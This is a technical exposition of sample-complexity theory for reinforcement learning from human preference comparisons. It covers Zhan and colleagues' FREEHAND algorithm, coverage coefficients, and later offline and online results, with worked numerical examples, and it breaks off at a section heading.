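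When a language model generates text, the state is already the full prefix, so the policy is history-dependent. The number of prefixes still grows exponentially with the length of the text. Developers avoid a table with an entry for every prefix by training a neural network on sampled responses to give next-token probabilities for any prefix. This makes the problem manageable in practice, but it loses the recursion's guarantee of finding the best policy.

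### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues ask how many comparisons a learner needs when the reward may be any function of the trajectory, ignoring computing time. Their algorithm, FREEHAND (short for "offline reinforcement learning with human feedback"), receives N labeled pairs of trajectories and a class G of candidate rewards. In each pair, τ₀ is drawn from a distribution μ₀ and τ₁ from μ₁, and the label is denoted o. Each reward in G assigns a number between 0 and r_max to every complete trajectory. In the basic version, the learner knows the transition probabilities.

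FREEHAND first finds the reward r̂ in G that makes the recorded labels most probable. It then keeps every candidate that explains the labels almost as well:

R(D) = { r ∈ G : log-likelihood of r ≥ log-likelihood of r̂ − ζ },

where ζ is a fixed allowance for chance. This confidence set takes the place of the ellipsoid that Zhu and colleagues use for linear rewards. An ellipsoid requires a parameter vector and a covariance matrix, while R(D) requires only that one can compute the likelihood of each candidate.

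The last step is worst-case planning. Among all history-dependent policies, FREEHAND returns the one that maximises

min_{r ∈ R(D)} ( J(π; r) − E_{τ∼μ_ref}[r(τ)] ),

where J(π; r) is the value of π if the reward is r, and μ_ref is a known reference distribution over trajectories. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the reference vector for linear rewards. The algorithm therefore judges each policy by its worst-case advantage over the reference.

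Suppose an environment allows only three trajectories, A, B and C, and the reward class contains every possible reward up to a high limit. Every comparison includes B, which is also the reference. A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and C beat B in all 3 of its comparisons. Maximum likelihood puts A's reward about 1 above B's and C's reward at the upper limit, so a greedy learner would pick C.

With ζ = 3, a policy that always produces A has a worst-case advantage of 0.46 over B. For a policy that always produces C, the worst case is −0.54, because three wins are weak evidence. The best policy produces C one time in ten and A otherwise, which gives a worst case of about 0.59. The mixture does better because the same reward must fit all the labels, and making it as unfavourable as possible to A uses the whole allowance ζ, leaving none for lowering the reward of C. The least favourable reward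 therefore depends on the policy, so the learner cannot find it once and then plan against it.

### Measuring the size of the class

The right value of ζ depends on how many rewards the class contains, because a larger class is more likely to include a wrong reward that fits the labels by luck. Most useful classes are infinite, so Zhan and colleagues count brackets instead of rewards. An ε-bracket consists of two functions, g¹ and g², that give lower and upper limits on the probability of each label for each pair of trajectories. For every pair of trajectories, the gaps between the limits, summed over the two possible labels, must total at most ε. The bracketing number N_G(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets such that the preference probabilities of every reward in G lie inside at least one of them.

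If one preference probability is completely unknown, each bracket can span ε/2, so about 2/ε brackets cover all the possibilities. If the class is finite, each candidate can have its own bracket of width zero, so the bracketing number is at most the number of candidates. For linear rewards with a sigmoid link, Zhan and colleagues bound the logarithm of the bracketing number by order d log(LB/ε), where L and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. Their proof covers the possible weight vectors with small balls. Moving the weights by a distance ε₁ changes the reward of any trajectory by at most Lε₁, so all weights in a small ball give nearly the same preference probabilities.

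When the reward on T trajectories is unrestricted, counting reward functions gives a lower bound on the bracketing number. If one trajectory has a fixed reward of 0 and each of the others has a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2^(T−1) possible reward functions. Any two of them assign different rewards to some trajectory, so one implies a 50% probability that this trajectory is preferred to the fixed one, and the other implies 73%. A bracket narrower than 0.46 cannot contain both, so the logarithm of the bracketing number is at least (T − 1) log 2. The number of comparisons in the guarantee is therefore at least proportional to T, which grows exponentially with H.

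The table gives the natural logarithm of N_G(1/N), the quantity that enters the guarantee, for N = 1,000,000 comparisons.

| Class of rewards | Logarithm of the bracketing number |
|---|---|
| 1,000 fixed candidates of any form | At most 6.9 |
| Linear with 50 features and LB = 1 | About 700, up to a constant factor |
| Any function of 20 binary actions | At least 727,000 |
| A neural network with 8 billion 32-bit weights | At most 1.8 × 10¹¹ |

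The first row shows that making the reward general, by dropping additivity and linearity, does not by itself require more data, because the bound is the same for a thousand arbitrary functions of the trajectory as for a thousand linear ones. More data is needed when the class has to contain a large share of all possible functions. The last row is only an upper limit, obtained by counting every setting of the weights, and the network's preference predictions may vary much less than that. But if the true logarithm is near the limit, the bound is far too loose to be useful for datasets of a few million comparisons.

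### Coverage that depends on the class

A reward can fit the data well and still be wrong about trajectories that the target policy produces. To measure how much this matters, write Δ_r(τ₀, τ₁) for r(τ₀) − r(τ₁) and Δ⋆ for the same difference under the true reward. Zhan and colleagues define the coefficient C_r as the largest value, over all r in G, of

E_{τ₀∼π_tar, τ₁∼μ_ref}[Δ⋆ − Δ_r] / √( E_{τ₀∼μ₀, τ₁∼μ₁}[(Δ⋆ − Δ_r)²] ),

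or zero if all these values are negative. The numerator is the amount by which r understates the target policy's advantage over the reference. The denominator is the typical error of r on pairs like those in the data. C_r is large if some candidate can be nearly right on the data and badly wrong about the target policy.

The earlier two-step problem has four trajectories, 00, 01, 10 and 11. In this example, each comparison pairs 00 with either 01 or 10, with equal probability. The target policy produces 11, which never appears in the data, and the reference is 00. If the reward class is additive, with errors u and v in the effects of the first and second actions, the error on 11 is u + v and the typical error on the data is √((u² + v²)/2). Their ratio is at most 2, reached when u = v, so C_r is at most 2. If the class contains every function of the trajectory, the data do not constrain the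 reward of 11, so C_r is infinite.

The same data can therefore cover a target policy for one reward class but not for another. When μ_ref = μ₁, C_r is at most the square root of the per-trajectory concentrability, and it reaches this bound when rewards are unrestricted. C_r is zero when μ_ref is the target policy's distribution.

Chen and colleagues, who also studied smooth nonlinear rewards, object that C_r is difficult to compute. It depends on the unknown true reward and a maximum over the whole reward class, so a developer cannot use it to check whether a dataset is good enough or to decide which comparisons to collect next. The guarantee is still valid, and FREEHAND does not need the value of C_r to run.

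### The guarantee

The main theorem of Zhan and colleagues assumes that the true reward lies in G and sets ζ to a constant times log(N_G(1/N)/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ √( c · C_r² κ² log(N_G(1/N)/δ) / N ),

where c is a universal constant and κ is the link constant. To come within ε of the target policy, a number of comparisons of order

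C_r² κ² log(N_G(1/N)/δ) / ε²

is enough. The trajectory length H does not appear in this expression. It can still affect all three factors, since longer trajectories may widen the range of rewards, enlarge the class and make the target policy harder to cover.

Suppose C_r = 2 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that κ² is about 26. With 1,000 candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the expression gives about 100,000 comparisons, leaving out the unknown constant c. Doubling the number of candidates increases this total by 7%, and doubling C_r quadruples it.

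If the target policy is the reference, C_r is zero and the bound reduces to J(π̂) ≥ J(μ_ref). Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend setting μ_ref to μ₁ or μ₀, so that the learned policy is at least as good as a policy that generated the data. If the learner has only samples from μ₁, it can replace the expected reference reward with an average over those samples, which adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N).

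### How the proof works

The proof begins by showing that the true reward r⋆ is in the confidence set. For any candidate fixed before the labels arrive, the ratio of its likelihood to that of r⋆ has an average of 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. The log-likelihood of a wrong candidate therefore rarely exceeds that of r⋆ by more than log(1/δ).

To extend this to the whole class, Zhan and colleagues apply the argument to the upper limit of every bracket. An upper limit is slightly too large to be a probability, but with brackets of width 1/N the average ratio over all N comparisons is at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is less than e. Summing the failure probabilities over all brackets replaces log(1/δ) with a constant times log(N_G(1/N)/δ), which is the allowance ζ. A second inequality, from earlier work on maximum likelihood, then bounds the mean squared error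 of the preference probabilities predicted by each reward in the set. On pairs like those in the data, this error is at most of order log(N_G(1/N)/δ)/N.

This part of the argument does not require preferences to come from a reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a bound of the same form for a general preference model. *LEASE* (2024), which proposes an offline method for learning from preferences, uses the bracketing version for its learned reward model.

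The link function can magnify these errors by a factor of up to κ, so the mean squared error in reward differences is of order κ² log(N_G(1/N)/δ)/N. By the definition of C_r, no reward in the set can understate the target policy's advantage by more than C_r times the square root of this quantity.

That leaves the learned policy π̂, which the data may hardly cover. Errors about it cancel as they did for linear rewards. Let A(π) be the true advantage of a policy over the reference and W(π) its worst-case advantage over the confidence set. Because r⋆ is in the set and π̂ maximises W,

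A(π̂) ≥ W(π̂) ≥ W(π_tar) ≥ A(π_tar) − C_r · (typical error on the data).

No line of the proof writes the reward as a sum or assumes that the policy is Markov.

### Recovering the linear bound

For linear rewards, each factor in the theorem has a familiar counterpart. The logarithm of the bracketing number becomes d, up to a logarithmic factor. To compare coverage, Zhan and colleagues replace the average over μ₀ and μ₁ in the denominator of C_r with the average over the N pairs in the dataset, and note that their proofs still hold. If φ(τ) is the feature vector of a trajectory, the numerator is then the inner product

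⟨ E_{τ₀∼π_tar, τ₁∼μ_ref}[φ(τ₀) − φ(τ₁)], θ⋆ − θ ⟩,

and the denominator is ‖θ⋆ − θ‖ in the Σ_D norm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the ratio by

C_lin = ‖ E_{τ₀∼π_tar, τ₁∼μ_ref}[φ(τ₀) − φ(τ₁)] ‖_{Σ_D⁻¹},

which is the coverage factor of Zhu and colleagues with λ = 0. The general theorem therefore gives a sample size of order C_lin² κ² d/ε² up to logarithms, the same dependence on coverage, dimension and precision as the linear analysis.

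The general theorem thus matches the linear one in the number of comparisons needed on problems that both cover. Linearity still helps with computation, because FREEHAND has no formula for the worst case.

### Unknown transitions

In practice the learner may also have to estimate how the environment responds. One might expect a reward on whole trajectories to require a model of whole trajectories, but Zhan and colleagues show that a separate model for each step is enough. Their extended algorithm fits the transition probabilities P_h at each step by maximum likelihood, using both trajectories of every pair. It keeps all models that fit almost as well as the best one, and then plans against the least favourable combination of reward and transitions. The bound on the loss gains a second term,

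H r_max √( c · C_P² log(H N_P(1/N)/δ) / N ),

where N_P is the largest bracketing number among the classes of transition models. The coefficient C_P compares errors in the transition probabilities where the target policy goes with errors where the data go. It is at most the largest ratio between the target policy's and the data's frequency of any state-action pair at any step, so the data need not contain the target's complete trajectories for this purpose.

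Per-step models suffice because the proof replaces the estimated transitions with the true ones one step at a time. Replacing the transition at step h changes the distribution of the next state. The expected trajectory reward from there may depend on the whole history, but it always lies between 0 and r_max. Each replacement therefore changes the policy's value by at most r_max times the error in the transition probabilities for the current state and action. There are H replacements, including one for the distribution of the first state, which gives the factor H r_max.

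With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition table has 400 entries per step, compared with the 2.6 × 10¹⁵ histories at step 10. Estimating transitions also requires no human labels, since every recorded trajectory shows which states followed which actions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a learner that starts with trajectories without rewards and then asks people for as few comparisons as possible. Its analysis separates out the error that a policy learned from these trajectories would have even if the true reward were known, which more comparisons cannot reduce.

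Unknown transitions also weaken the guarantee relative to the reference policy, which generated the data. If the target policy is the reference policy, C_r is zero but the transition term generally remains, so the learned policy can be slightly worse than the reference.

### Computing the worst case

Zhan and colleagues describe the planning step as "computationally hard in general" but do not prove it. A construction based on Boolean satisfiability supports the claim even when the confidence set contains only one reward. Suppose each of H actions sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false, and the reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. If a satisfying assignment exists, the best policy earns 1, and any policy that earns more than ½ on average produces such an assignment in most episodes. A planner that always found a good policy quickly would therefore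 solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. FREEHAND must also find the least favourable reward for each policy.

As a practical alternative, Zhan and colleagues propose a Lagrangian version, which replaces the strict limit on the likelihood with a penalty:

max_π min_r { J(π; r) − E_{τ∼μ_ref}[r(τ)] − β Σ_n log P_r(oⁿ | τⁿ₀, τⁿ₁) }.

Here P_r is the label probability under reward r, and β sets how closely the reward must fit the labels. A large β keeps the reward close to the maximum likelihood estimate, with little pessimism, while a small β lets the reward penalize any policy that strays from the reference.

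Both the policy and the reward can be neural networks, trained in alternation. To update the policy, one samples a trajectory τ from it and moves the parameters in the direction

r(τ) Σ_h ∇ log π_h(a_h | history up to step h).

(The formula as printed omits the logarithm and conditions only on the current state.) This update needs only the total reward of a finished trajectory, so it doesn't require a Bellman recursion. The reward network's update lowers its score for a trajectory from the current policy, raises its score for a trajectory from the reference, and fits the network to a randomly chosen label.

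The theorem applies to an exact solution of the original problem, which the alternating updates may not reach. In the formula example, a policy that has never produced a satisfying assignment receives zero reward on every sample, so it has nothing to learn from. Zhan and colleagues report no experiments with the method. They are optimistic because a similar relaxation has succeeded in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards directly.

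The Lagrangian version is closely related to the value-incentivized method of Cen and colleagues, which also combines a likelihood term with a penalty on high values. Their method puts the minimum over rewards outside the maximum over policies, so it evaluates each candidate reward at its best policy. The KL term gives the inner maximum a closed form, so the method doesn't need alternating updates. With the same KL term added to the Lagrangian version and the sigmoid link, the two orders of optimization lead to the same policy whenever the class of reward functions is convex. Linear rewards and the set of all bounded trajectory rewards are convex, but the functions that a neural network can represent generally are not. Chi and colleagues cite a guarantee that the loss shrinks as 1/√N under linear function approximation when the data have sufficient coverage.

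### Later offline results

Several later papers keep a general reward class but change the other assumptions. Chen and colleagues list four groups that published such analyses in 2024, with bounds that, like FREEHAND's, combine a coverage coefficient with the complexity of the reward class. Chen and colleagues' own bound relies on the gradient condition described earlier. One version of the bound depends on the learned parameters instead of the true ones, so it can be computed.

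However, the policies in the analysis choose actions from the current state alone, so the target is the best Markov policy. In the light-and-button example, a policy that earns ½ would meet that target. The restriction does not lower the best achievable reward when the state contains the full history, as in text generation.

Ren and Xie go back to additive rewards and in return avoid planning over histories. Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), maintains a policy, a candidate reward for every step and a critic f that estimates future reward. In each round, it selects the critic and the rewards that minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

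- the policy's estimated advantage over the actions in the data;
- the extent to which the critic violates the Bellman recursion for the candidate rewards;
- the squared error in predicting the recorded outcomes from the sum of those rewards.

Minimising the estimated advantage makes the method pessimistic. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. Its new probabilities are proportional to π(a | s) · exp(f(s, a)/η), where η controls the size of the change. After K rounds, OPAC picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

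If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the learner observes a noisy total for each of n trajectories, the loss is of order H²√(C_sa/n), up to logarithms, where C_sa is the per-step concentrability. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the order H²/√n in the worst case, even with deterministic transitions and good coverage. When the data are comparisons instead of totals, they replace the squared error with the logistic loss and obtain the same dependence on H and C_sa, up to constants from the preference model, which usually include κ.

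OPAC needs no model of the transitions, but unlike FREEHAND it requires a condition called completeness. For every policy, candidate reward and critic, the class of critics must contain a good approximation to the result of one step of the Bellman recursion. Adding critics to the class can break this condition, because the class must then also approximate the results of applying the recursion to the new critics. FREEHAND needs only the true reward and the true transitions to lie in their classes, which remains true if those classes are enlarged.

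## How much of the target policy the data must cover

FREEHAND's guarantee depends on the coefficient C_r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Theorists therefore often use concentrability coefficients, which depend only on how often either single steps or complete trajectories occur under the target policy and in the data. The choice between the two can determine whether the number of comparisons needed grows polynomially or exponentially with episode length. Published results appear to disagree about which kind of coverage is necessary.

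### Counting steps or complete trajectories

Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let μ_h(s, a) be the frequency of the same event in the data. The per-step concentrability is

C_st = max over h, s and a of d_h(s, a)/μ_h(s, a).

The per-trajectory concentrability is the same ratio for complete trajectories:

C_tr = max over τ of d(τ)/μ(τ).

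C_tr is infinite if the target policy can produce a trajectory that never occurs in the data, and C_st is infinite if it can produce a state-action pair that never occurs there. C_st cannot exceed C_tr, because the frequency of a state-action pair is the sum of the frequencies of all trajectories that contain it.

C_tr can be far larger than C_st. Suppose there is one state per step, the data were collected by flipping a fair coin to choose between two actions at each of H steps, and the target policy always takes action 0. The target policy takes this action twice as often as it appears in the data, so C_st = 2. But only one of the 2^H equally likely trajectories consists entirely of 0s, so C_tr = 2^H, which is 1,024 for ten steps. More generally, if the target's action appears in the data with probability 1/C at each step, independently of the other steps, then C_st = C and C_tr = C^H.

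Zhan and colleagues state this gap as a proposition: for any C ≥ 1 and any H, some problem has C_st = C and C_tr = C^H. Their proof shows a slightly different result, because its data lack one of the target policy's trajectories, which makes C_tr infinite.

A guarantee that depends on C_st is therefore much more useful for long episodes. Process feedback usually allows such a guarantee, because every state-action pair in the data has its own label. With outcome feedback, the learner has to work out what each step contributed.

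### Every action covered, but not the best sequence

In the earlier two-step problem with actions 0 and 1, the second state does not record the first action. If the dataset contains only the sequences 00 and 11, in equal proportion, then each action makes up half of the data at each step, so C_st is 2 for any policy that always produces the same sequence.

Rewards A and B are both additive. Reward A gives 1 for action 1 at the first step and 1 for action 0 at the second. Reward B gives 1 for the opposite action at each step.

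| Sequence | Share of the data | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Both sequences in the data total 1 under either reward. People would prefer each half the time, so no number of comparisons could distinguish A from B. Numerical scores would not help, since the scores for each sequence would average 1. In the earlier notation, where the reward relative to 00 is ua₁ + va₂, the data determine only u + v, but the value of 01 depends on v alone.

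Every policy, however cautious, loses at least 1 under reward A or reward B. Its values under the two rewards add up to 2, and the best possible value under each is 2, so its two losses also add up to 2.

Zhan and colleagues use essentially this example to prove their Theorem 2. Their trajectories have H steps, and each has the same action at every step except one of the last two. Swapping the names of the actions at the last step turns this into the problem above. They prove that for any C > 1 and H ≥ 2, there are problems with C_st ≤ C on which every algorithm has an expected loss of at least a constant times min{C − 1, 1}, regardless of the number of comparisons.

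The rewards in these problems are additive, so additivity alone does not make per-step coverage sufficient. Process feedback on the same data would solve the problem, because labeling each step would identify which action earned the reward. Zhan and colleagues call this the first theoretical separation between ordinary offline reinforcement learning and its preference-based version, and conclude that trajectory-wise feedback is intrinsically harder to learn from.

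### What changes when one policy collects the data

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) come close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that for additive rewards, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process feedback, up to factors polynomial in H. Their method uses half of the data to fit per-step rewards to the observed totals by least squares, as PARTED does. It then labels the other half with the estimated rewards and runs any offline algorithm designed for process feedback on it.

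If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy π is at most of order

H^(3/2) √( C_st log(|R|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate rewards, and C_st refers to π. No trajectory-level coefficient appears.

The result depends on what they call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let f(τ) be the fitted total minus the true total. Least squares makes f(τ) small on the data, but the errors at single steps could still be large and cancel within each trajectory. The lemma says that this does little harm to other policies:

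E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · C_st · E_data[f(τ)²].

The proof splits each episode's error at a state s that appears often in the data. If one Markov policy collected the data, what happens after s is independent of how the episode reached s. Suppose the accumulated error before s were 0 in half of the episodes and 1 in the other half. The error after s would have the same distribution in both halves, so it could not cancel both values, and the total would often be wrong. Since the totals are nearly right, the error before s must almost always be close to some constant b(s), and the error after s close to −b(s).

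By the same reasoning, the error on a transition from s to s′ must be close to b(s′) − b(s). This is potential-based shaping, the transformation that leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. Along a trajectory made of such transitions, these terms cancel and only small discrepancies remain.

It remains to move from the data to the policy π. Call a transition bad if its error does not have this form. Bad transitions are rare in the data, and π makes each of them at most C_st times as often, because the probability of the next state is the same for both policies. Over H steps, the chance that π makes any bad transition is therefore at most H · C_st times a small number. Jia and colleagues arrive at

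P_π(|f| ≥ η) ≤ 33 · H · C_st · P_data(|f| ≥ η/(15H)).

Rescaling η by 15H contributes a factor of order H² to the mean squared error, bringing the total factor to H³. The proof compares the two policies only one transition at a time, so it does not need to multiply ratios over the whole trajectory.

The proof's constant is 7,425, which makes the lemma weak for short episodes. With C_st = 2, the lemma's factor is below 2^H only when H is at least 29. The true factor can be much smaller. In the coin-flip data, the error at each step is an average plus or minus g_h, with independent signs. If m is the sum of the averages, the mean squared error over trajectories is m² + Σ g_h², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared error on any one trajectory is at most H + 1 times that. For ten steps this factor is 11, while C_tr is 1,024.

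For comparisons, Jia and colleagues treat a pair of trajectories as one episode of 2H steps and reverse the sign of the errors in the second half. The lemma then bounds the error in the reward difference. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the bound by V_max · e^(2V_max), where V_max is the highest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 if V_max = 1 and about 5 billion if V_max = 10.

The simple method's guarantee also requires C_st to be small for every policy under consideration, because the method fits a single reward before choosing a policy, and the data may cover the chosen policy badly. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues remove this requirement with a pessimistic algorithm that keeps all transition and reward models that fit the data and plans for the worst case among them. This algorithm needs per-step coverage of only the optimal policy.

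### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie's OPAC, the actor-critic algorithm described earlier, has a better dependence on H. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, OPAC's loss is of order H²√(C_st/n), so about H⁴C_st/ε² trajectories are enough. The pessimistic method of Jia and colleagues needs about H⁵C_st/ε² on the same scale. In both cases C_st refers to the optimal policy.

The matching lower bound of H²/√n holds when H is large, n ≥ 64H² and C_st ≤ 2. Ren and Xie describe the hard problem as a deterministic chain with one state per step and two actions.

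To see how such a chain produces H², suppose that at every step one action is better than the other by δ, and the learner does not know which. The label has the right average but can be as noisy as its range allows, for example if every label is either 0 or H. From n such labels, the learner can estimate the effect of one step's action to within about H/√n. If δ is just below that, the learner guesses wrong at a constant fraction of the H steps and loses about Hδ, which is of order H²/√n.

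For process feedback, Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of order H³/ε² trajectories. They conclude that replacing H labels with one increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of H. This compares the worst case for each kind of feedback, and the two worst cases can occur on different problems. On the chain itself, with a separate label between 0 and 1 for each step, the learner can estimate each action's effect to within about 1/√n, so its loss is of order H/√n and it needs only about H²/ε² trajectories. Using one label per trajectory therefore increases the number needed on the chain by a factor of H², rather than H.

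The H⁴ factor also depends on the labels having noise of order H. If a label were the sum of H independent step rewards of 0 or 1, its noise would be of order √H, and the same calculation would give H³/ε².

Ren and Xie say that their bounds match in every parameter, up to logarithmic factors. But those factors include the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. If either action can be better at each step of the chain, there are 2^H candidates, and the logarithm grows in proportion to H. The lower bound also keeps C_st at 2 or less, so it does not show how the loss must grow with C_st. Jia and colleagues cite a separate lower bound of order C_st/ε² for that dependence.

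When the data contain comparisons instead of scores, OPAC's leading term is the same except for constant factors that depend on the preference model. Ren and Xie treat the model as fixed, but these constants depend on its behavior over the full range of totals, from 0 to H, so they can hide an exponential factor caused by one-sided comparisons.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage can leave a permanent error for additive rewards, while the two later papers, by Jia and colleagues and by Ren and Xie, prove that it is enough. The results differ because Zhan and colleagues allow the trajectories to follow any distribution, whereas the later papers assume independent episodes from one Markov policy. For C between 1 and 2, Zhan and colleagues' construction uses data that no policy could produce, because the starting states have different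 frequencies from those in the environment.

The data with only 00 and 11 violate that assumption. The second state is the same in both sequences, so a Markov policy that sometimes chooses 0 there and sometimes 1 would do so whatever the first action was, and would also produce 01 and 10.

The proof of the lemma also fails here. Suppose the true reward is A and the fitted reward is B. For 00, the fitted reward is too high by 1 at the first step and too low by 1 at the second. For 11, the signs are reversed. The error before the second state is 1 in half of the episodes and −1 in the other half, but the later error always cancels it because the second action depends on the first. The total error is therefore zero in every episode in the data, but 2 or −2 on the missing sequences. The lemma's inequality is false for these data, even though C_st is only 2.

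If the second state also recorded the first action, the data would be Markov, because the policy that generated them would repeat the recorded action. But the target sequence 01 would take action 1 in a state where the data contain only action 0, so C_st would be infinite. The theorems for additive rewards would then give no guarantee, which is correct because the data still do not identify the reward of 01.

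The papers also treat the two trajectories in each pair differently, but this does not explain the conflict. Zhan and colleagues define C_st by the distribution of the first trajectory, while the later papers draw both trajectories from the same policy. But in the proof of Theorem 2, both trajectories have the same distribution too, so they cover the target equally well at each step.

OPAC also requires value-function classes that satisfy completeness. The example has one state per step, and the class of all value tables within the possible range of rewards satisfies completeness exactly. The reward class can also contain the true reward. If Ren and Xie's theorem allowed arbitrary trajectory distributions, it would therefore imply a vanishing loss on a problem where Theorem 2 rules that out. Their assumption about the data is essential to the theorem, although their paper presents it as part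 of the basic setting.

A dataset can easily violate this assumption. If half the episodes come from a policy that always takes action 0 and half from one that always takes action 1, each policy is Markov, but the pooled data contain only the action sequences 00 and 11. OPAC's output can have the same problem, because it picks one of K policies at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Pooling is harmless if one of the policies covers the target by itself, since the result then applies to that policy's share of the data.

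The problem also arises when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose a fraction q of the episodes are split equally between 01 and 10, and the rest are split equally between 00 and 11. The table gives C_st and C_tr for a target policy that always produces 01. Its last column gives the largest possible ratio of an additive reward's squared error on 01 to its mean squared error on the data, which is 1 + 1/q.

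| Share of 01 and 10 (q) | C_st | C_tr | Largest error ratio, additive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent actions) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 1% | 2 | 200 | 101 |
| 0% | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

C_st is the same in every row, so checking it would not reveal the problem. At q = 1%, the learner needs about 34 times as many scored trajectories as it does with independent actions to guarantee the same accuracy on 01.

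Data from one Markov policy are sufficient for additive rewards, but not always necessary. In an earlier example, comparisons among 00, 01 and 10 identified the additive reward of 11 because the data varied each action separately. If the second state does not record the first action, no Markov policy could have produced those three sequences without also producing 11.

A learner with access to the environment can create that variation. Jia and colleagues analyse methods that start new episodes from chosen state-action pairs and label each pair by the final outcomes. They prove that the advantage function of any policy, Q(s, a) − V(s), can then serve as a reward for each step. The advantage equals the true reward after potential-based shaping with V as the potential, averaged over the next state, so it has the same best policy.

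Ranking choices by their summed Q-values can favor the wrong one. Suppose one first action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while another gives nothing immediately and 0.8 at the second step. The Q-values over the two steps sum to 1 for the first choice and 1.6 for the second, because both of the second choice's Q-values include the later reward. The guarantee for advantage functions requires the chosen pairs to cover what any policy might do, which is a stronger condition than covering the target policy.

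### What a general reward needs in addition

Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 3 concerns rewards that may depend on the whole trajectory. For any C > 1, it gives problems with C_tr ≤ C on which every algorithm has an expected loss of at least a constant times

min{ C − 1, √((C − 1)/N) },

where N is the number of comparisons. When C is at least 2, the data in the proof contain a sequence of identical actions with probability 1/C, and a sequence of the other action otherwise. The first sequence is either slightly better or slightly worse than every alternative. Only comparisons between the two sequences help to decide which, and about 2N/C of the comparisons are of this kind when C is large. FREEHAND's upper bound grows in the same way with C_tr and N, since C_r is at most √C_tr when the reference distribution is that of the data.

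Theorems 2 and 3 leave open whether a general reward could also be learned from per-step coverage if the data were Markov, although Zhan and colleagues take them together to mean that the dependence on C_tr is essential. Theorem 3 does not by itself distinguish C_st from C_tr, because when the rare sequence is the best one, the data contain its action with probability 1/C at every step, so both coefficients equal C. Theorem 2 does distinguish them, but only with data that no single Markov policy could have collected.

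A small C_st does not guarantee that the data are enough to find a good policy. Suppose that a fair coin flip determines each of H actions, and that one unknown sequence of actions has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. A single Markov policy collects these data, and C_st is 2 whichever sequence has the reward. For H = 20, there are 1,048,576 sequences. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 trajectories, so it includes the rewarded sequence with a probability of at most 1.9%. If that sequence is missing, every comparison is between two trajectories with reward 0, so the labels are random and give no information about which sequence has the reward.

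There are 2^20 candidate rewards, whose logarithm is only about 14, so the size of the reward class is not the obstacle. With an additive reward, the learner would have to find only 20 differences between actions, and each trajectory would give some information about all of them. Ren and Xie prove a similar exponential lower bound for the all-success reward, so even a reward built from separate steps can have this difficulty when the step rewards are not added together.

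The change-of-measure lemma also applies to FREEHAND. It implies that C_r² is at most of order H³C_st if the reward class is additive, a single Markov policy collected both trajectories in each pair, and that policy is also the reference. No such bound holds for general rewards. The table compares exact values for coin-flip data and a target that always produces the best sequence. In the last column, the reward class contains one candidate reward for each possible winning sequence.

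| Steps | C_st | C_tr | C_r², additive rewards | C_r², one winning sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | At most 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | At most 10 | 262,144 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.1 × 10¹² | At most 20 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |

The number of comparisons in FREEHAND's guarantee is proportional to C_r². A class of general rewards therefore needs data in which the target's whole trajectories, or trajectories that the class treats as similar, are reasonably common. For an additive class, it is enough that the target's state-action pairs are common and that actions at different steps vary separately in the data. A linear reward on features of the whole trajectory can also avoid dependence on C_tr if the compared trajectories vary in the features that matter to the target.

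When a language model generates text one token at a time, the per-step coverage coefficient C_st equals the trajectory coefficient C_tr, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, because the last state and action together contain the whole response. If every token of a 100-token response is 10% more likely under the target policy than under the model that produced the data, the whole response is about 13,800 times as likely. Jia and colleagues expect their bounds to help more in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

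For text, the problem is limited when the target policy stays close to the data policy. Suppose the target maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the data policy, and rewards for the same prompt differ by at most R. Then each response, whatever its length, is at most e^(R/β) times as likely under the target as under the data policy, so C_tr is at most e^(R/β).

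## Learning when the learner chooses what to compare

An online learner can collect comparisons that a fixed dataset lacks. In each round it chooses two policies, generates a trajectory from each, and asks a person which trajectory is better. Theorists usually measure its performance by regret, the total value lost over T rounds relative to the best policy. If the regret is at most c√T, after about c²/ε² rounds a policy picked at random from those already used is within ε of the best on average.

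The learner has to find out about untried trajectories without using too many rounds on bad ones. Optimistic algorithms keep every reward function that fits the labels so far and follow the policy with the highest value under any of them. The learner loses little if the policy is nearly as good as that reward function predicts. If it is much worse, the new labels help to rule that reward function out. Regret therefore depends on how many times a reward function that fits all past labels can still be badly wrong about the next trajectory.

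*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (2013) contains the simplest version of this argument, for additive rewards that the learner observes directly. In each episode, the learner either earns the optimal reward or gains a constraint that lowers the "eluder dimension" of the remaining candidates by one. The eluder dimension therefore limits the number of suboptimal episodes.

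### Counting surprises

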